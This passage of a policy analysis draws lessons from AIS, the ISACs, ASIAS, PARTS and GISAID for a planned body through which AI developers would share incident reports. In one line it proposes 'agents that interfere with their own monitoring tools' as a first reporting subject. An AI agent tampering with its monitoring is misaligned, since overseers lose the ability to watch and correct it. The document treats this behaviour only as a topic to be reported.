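The model assumes that costs and benefits are the same for everyone in every round, that the other members keep contributing, and that members care only about their own gains. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody expels an honest member by mistake. With b = 4 and q = 10%, a 5% chance per round of wrongful expulsion raises the threshold from 0.77 to 0.91. At 7.5%, no amount of patience is enough, because a member that expects to lose access anyway may as well save the cost of contributing.

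### A free exchange that lost two thirds of its members

DHS started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the 2015 Act. Companies and agencies use this free, voluntary service to exchange technical warnings that computers can read, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

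| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 252 | 268 | 304 | 150 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Warnings shared (millions) | 1.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

AIS had more than 100 members in both 2022 and 2024, but its output depended on one member each year. The collapse in 2022 came mostly from the loss of a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million warnings. The agency left because of security concerns, according to The Record. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants.

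Poor-quality information probably drove some members away. The inspector general found that the information shared in 2019 and 2020 "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Membership peaked in 2020 and halved the next year. In the model, b had fallen. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA, which runs AIS, had also stopped recruiting for a time without explaining why.

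Fear of lawsuits or regulators is a less likely explanation for the drop in participation. Federal agencies have much less to fear from a regulator than companies do, but between 2020 and 2021 the number taking part fell by 60%, from 52 to 21, while the number of other participants fell by 49%.

AIS also has no way to discourage free-riding. The government can't make its warnings conditional on what a company sends, so a company that sends nothing still gets them. In the model, this means q is zero and a purely selfish member never gains by contributing. Members that do contribute must have other reasons, such as a security firm wanting to advertise how much it can see.

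The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on AIS. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those interviewed found it useful. Satisfied users are probably more likely to reply, so the low response rate is a bad sign that outweighs the positive feedback.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, so each warning cost more than $11 in 2023 and little more than $1 in 2024, but the 2024 warnings weren't necessarily more useful. A single good warning about agents could be more useful than a million server addresses, so an AI body should count how many recipients changed something because of a warning.

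CISA also gave participants little reason to plan ahead. Four days before the 2015 Act expired in September 2025, the inspector general reported that CISA had not decided whether to keep AIS running long term.

### Who pays for the sector centres

The sector centres, or ISACs, depend less on one government programme, but most need continued funding. Banks founded theirs in 1999 and have supported it largely through membership fees. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, relied on federal money for about two decades, so its members could join for free.

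In March 2025 CISA cut roughly $10 million a year from the Multi-State ISAC and a related centre for election offices. The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, the same day the 2015 Act first lapsed. The Multi-State ISAC had already begun charging members in June, according to *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026), a magazine from CIS, the non-profit that runs it. The ISAC was still operating a year later.

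One advantage of a fee over a subsidy is that members stop paying when the service isn't worth the money. AIS could decline for years without CISA having to find out why. But a fee can also drive out a small town with one computer technician while a large state stays, even though the town needs the warnings more. The remaining members then stop hearing about attacks on small towns, where criminals may first try new methods.

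An AI body would have the same problem with small companies that run agents built by others. Frontier developers can afford a large fee, so they could pay most of the cost while small companies join for little or nothing.

### Two pools of data at MITRE

MITRE holds safety data shared by competing companies in two industries. The older pool is the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which started in 2007. Airlines contribute flight data and their crews' safety reports. MITRE removes identifying details, and industry and FAA representatives decide together what to study. An airline can compare its own rate of risky landings, for example, with the industry average, but can't see a named rival's rate.

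By 2021 the participating airlines accounted for about 99% of American airline operations. That is unusual for a voluntary system, and the benchmark helps explain it, because an airline has to contribute to learn how it compares. But the secrecy also affected the FAA's own safety inspectors, and in 2013 the transportation department's inspector general criticised how little access they had to the pool's information.

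The second pool, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), began in 2018 as a project of the US car safety regulator and several carmakers. It first studied a narrow question, whether driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking prevent crashes. Carmakers told MITRE which vehicles had which features, and MITRE matched these lists with police reports of crashes. The 2022 study covered 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers and found that automatic braking roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front. A study published in 2025 covered 98 million vehicles.

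PARTS shows that rivals will pool data through a neutral third party when the data is fairly harmless, such as a list of cars with automatic brakes, which doesn't reveal any failures. ASIAS is a better precedent for AI incidents because it includes mistakes, but the airlines had already spent years building confidential reporting programmes with the FAA. They also make millions of flights a year, so an average conceals any one airline's record much better than a total for six AI developers would conceal any one developer's.

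### How GISAID won over wary governments

The virus database GISAID has both won and lost trust on a much larger scale. It grew out of a dispute about influenza.

Laboratories around the world had long sent flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the virus and choose vaccine strains. In 2006 Indonesia had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and the disease killed about 60% of the people known to have it. Then an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to the WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied the viruses but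 couldn't afford the vaccines, and on 20 December 2006 it stopped sharing samples.

The United States argued that new international health rules required countries to share viruses. Fidler found Indonesia's legal position plausible, because no treaty in force at the time clearly required it to share. But he rejected Indonesia's comparison of itself with countries that control access to their rare plants and animals, because Indonesia had not cultivated the virus and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

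The WHO could not force Indonesia to cooperate, so it had to bargain. In May 2007 its member states passed a resolution calling for fairer access to vaccines. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but that the underlying dispute remained unresolved. In the model's terms, Indonesia thought its c was high and its b was close to zero, and better detection would not have changed either.

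Genetic data caused a separate dispute. The Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States kept H5N1 sequences in a section of its database open only to contributors of such sequences (Shu and McCauley 2017, *GISAID*). This is the strict reciprocity that the model favours. It excluded free-riders, but also scientists who could have helped to analyse the virus. In 2006 the Italian veterinary scientist Ilaria Capua was offered access in return for sequence data from a Nigerian outbreak. She declined and put the data in GenBank, a public archive.

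Anyone can download data from GenBank anonymously. A scientist who deposits a sequence there may see a rival publish an analysis of it first, and a government can't tell who is using its data.

GISAID launched in May 2008 with terms between these two extremes. Peter Bogner, a studio executive with experience in licensing media content, provided most of the start-up money and led about 18 months of negotiations over an access agreement, according to Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett (2017), in *Data, disease and diplomacy*. Anyone may join, but only after proving their identity and agreeing to:

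- credit the people who supplied the data;
- make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory it came from;
- keep the data from anyone who hasn't registered; and
- place no restrictions of their own on it.

Contributors keep whatever rights they had, and companies may use the data to develop vaccines. Under these terms, contributors no longer had to give up credit or control to share data, and registration let GISAID see who had used it. Indonesia began sharing H5N1 data again through GISAID in 2008, although it had won only part of what it wanted, since the agreement didn't guarantee anyone cheap vaccines.

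GISAID's first crisis came a year later, when it and the Swiss institute that had built its database both claimed to own the project, according to Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy*. Because the contributors still owned their data, GISAID could move it to a new database in Germany with their permission. Contributors to an AI body should have the same right to move their reports elsewhere if its operator fails.

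In 2013 China reported human infections with a new bird flu, H7N9, and put the first three patients' sequences on GISAID the same day. Chinese scientists then complained that Novartis and its American partners were using the data to develop a vaccine without involving them. Bogner mediated, the partners agreed to work with the Chinese scientists, and the vaccine project went ahead. Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett saw this as a sign that GISAID could manage conflict, but the settlement also depended on one person's contacts. They warned that GISAID needed a plan for its future leadership, and in 2015 the German government had asked for a more permanent institution.

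By then GISAID had withdrawn access from about ten of its 6,500 active users (about 0.16%). It could see who downloaded data but not whether they passed it on. No one knew how many sequences countries were still withholding.

### How GISAID lost the trust of some users

Chinese scientists released the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. According to *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing*, GISAID eventually held more than 16 million genomes of the virus, about twice as many as GenBank. That was more than ninety times the size of GISAID's collection in October 2016, when it held about 172,000 flu viruses.

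GISAID has acknowledged that its governance did not adapt quickly enough as its operations grew. In 2021 a dozen scientists described an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters, according to *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* in the journal Science. In March 2023 GISAID banned scientists who had used its data to argue that the pandemic had a natural origin, but soon reversed the decision, The Hindu reported. A month later Science reported that GISAID had cut off researchers, possibly in retaliation for criticism. GISAID denied this but said it was working to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post.

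The most damaging dispute was over bulk data feeds. Nextstrain, a project that draws family trees of viruses to help people spot new variants, had received a feed of coronavirus data since early 2020. On 1 October 2025 GISAID stopped updating it, saying its "resources are limited". Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, replied that GISAID could keep one file up to date for all such projects. They rejected an offer to have GISAID run Nextstrain's analysis, partly because they constantly revise their methods. Nextstrain still publishes trees based on open archives, but these trees cover fewer regions because many countries send data mainly to GISAID.

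In its replies to Nextstrain that autumn, GISAID also accused the project of past breaches, such as publishing supplementary data against its terms. Nextstrain (2025) called much of this a misrepresentation. Then GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gave reasons for ending four feeds:

| Whose feed | GISAID's reason for ending it |
|---|---|
| An evolutionary biologist | Gave data and login details to people who had not accepted the terms |
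| Developers of a mutation tracker | Kept taking data while leaving the tracker out of date for long periods |
| Developer of a variant dashboard | Let anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses |
| Developer of software for viral family trees | Few people downloaded the regional data packages made from the feed |

The first and third entries are serious if true, because they would have broken the promise that persuaded governments to share. GISAID points out that all four developers kept their ordinary access, and that its Compliance Board heard and rejected an appeal over the mutation tracker. The last entry, which refers to Nextstrain, doesn't describe a breach. *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) says that the packages were only a by-product of the feed, which existed to keep the public trees current.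 Nextstrain's feed was still off in February 2026.

Much of the problem is that outsiders can't settle all of these claims. GISAID gave several reasons at different times, and users couldn't check a published scale of penalties to see whether it was treating them like everyone else. Because members act on the risk they perceive, this looks like the wrongful-expulsion case in the model, whether or not each decision was right.

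Users of GISAID's data have complained the most, while many contributors have stayed. Some contributors may trust GISAID more because it enforces its terms strictly. An AI body could face the same split, since secrecy rules that reassure developers may frustrate researchers who need the developers' data.

Critics also lack a good replacement. Think Global Health argues that the world can't rely on a private organisation that can cut off access on its own authority. It also faults the public archives for having little governance and allowing anonymous downloads, and notes that Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, is still small. It favours a new database under the WHO, but the WHO's negotiations over access to pathogens were still deadlocked in September 2026, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*.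 The bargain Indonesia had demanded almost 20 years earlier, viruses in return for vaccines, was still unsettled.

### An order for starting up

These cases suggest an order in which an AI body could start work.

1. **Recruit a few members.** Five to ten companies can get to know one another's staff and notice when one goes quiet. PARTS published its first large study with eight carmakers. AIS grew to 304 participants without securing enough regular contributors to survive the loss of one.

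2. **Keep the scope narrow.** The first subject could be agents that interfere with their own monitoring tools. PARTS began with driver-assistance features, and GISAID handled only influenza for more than a decade. It declined a request to take on Ebola because its leaders thought it lacked the capacity. Its worst troubles came after it expanded quickly, although a pandemic left it little choice.

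3. **Begin with low-risk information.** Members could first share counts, tests and findings they were about to publish anyway, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did. A mistake at this stage does little damage. But a clean record with harmless data is weak evidence that the body can protect dangerous data, because few hackers or lawyers would have wanted the harmless kind. The body should therefore raise the sensitivity in steps and have outsiders test its security before each one.

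4. **Send something useful back quickly.** NASA's reporting system for pilots was sending out alerts within three months of opening, whereas AIS sent out millions of warnings of uneven quality. The body could promise each contributor a reply within five working days, saying whether anyone else had seen the same problem. More frequent exchanges also help in the model. A δ of 0.76 per year is about 0.93 per quarter, which is well above the 0.77 threshold if the chance of noticing silence is still 10% per round. PARTS is a partial exception, since its members waited about four years for the first large study, but they were few and had agreed on the question in advance.

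5. **Publish the rules for breaches before anyone breaks them.** The rules should list the penalties, from a warning to expulsion, and give the accused member the evidence, time to reply and an appeal to people who don't work for the body. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had shared fisheries, forests or irrigation water successfully for a long time usually punished a first offence lightly. A light first penalty also does less harm if the accusation turns out to be wrong. For GISAID, such rules might have meant giving Nextstrain several months' notice and keeping its feed on during an appeal. An AI body should suspend access immediately only if a member is leaking something dangerous.

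6. **Admit more members once the first ones are getting value.** Carmakers founded their own cybersecurity centre in 2015 and later let in suppliers and truck makers. The AI body could set a test in advance, such as a year without a serious leak and at least half of its members having changed a product because of a warning.

AIS and GISAID provide fairly direct evidence for giving useful feedback and setting clear rules on breaches. The evidence for starting with few members is weaker because it comes mostly from exchanges that survived, and nobody knows how many small ones failed unnoticed.

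The US government's effort to share information about software flaws that AI has found, launched in July 2026, follows a different order. It was meant from the start to include AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its subject is narrow, but its intended membership is broad. Broad membership makes sense for urgent flaws that many organisations need to fix, but it would be riskier for candid accounts of a developer's own mistakes.

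### When the first members write the rules

One objection to starting small is that the first members will set the rules for everyone who joins later. If six frontier developers found the body, they may define incidents in ways that suit them, choose software that only a large company can afford to connect to, and set fees that keep out start-ups. A newcomer would then have to accept those terms or stay out and miss the warnings.

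Indonesia's dispute with the WHO shows how a sharing network can lose a member's trust. The WHO's network for sharing virus samples dated from 1952, and its customs worked well for countries with drug companies. Indonesia withheld samples that everyone needed, at a time when scientists feared a pandemic.

Ordinary voting may not solve the problem. Suppose the six founders require a three-quarters vote to change a rule, and 12 more members then join. A change now needs 14 of 18 votes, so the 12 newcomers can't pass one unless at least two founders vote for it.

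Defenders of starting small can fairly argue that somebody has to go first and that 50 organisations with different interests might never agree. GISAID is a partial model, because Bogner consulted governments, scientists and companies around the world before the access agreement took effect. An AI body could consult small developers, foreign governments and people harmed by AI before its first members sign.

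The founding rules should also expire. After two years, for instance, they could lapse unless a simple majority of current members approved them again. With 18 members, that takes ten votes, so the six founders would have to persuade at least four newcomers. The founders would then worry that newcomers might vote to open old reports, so new rules, like a change of purpose, should apply only to later reports.
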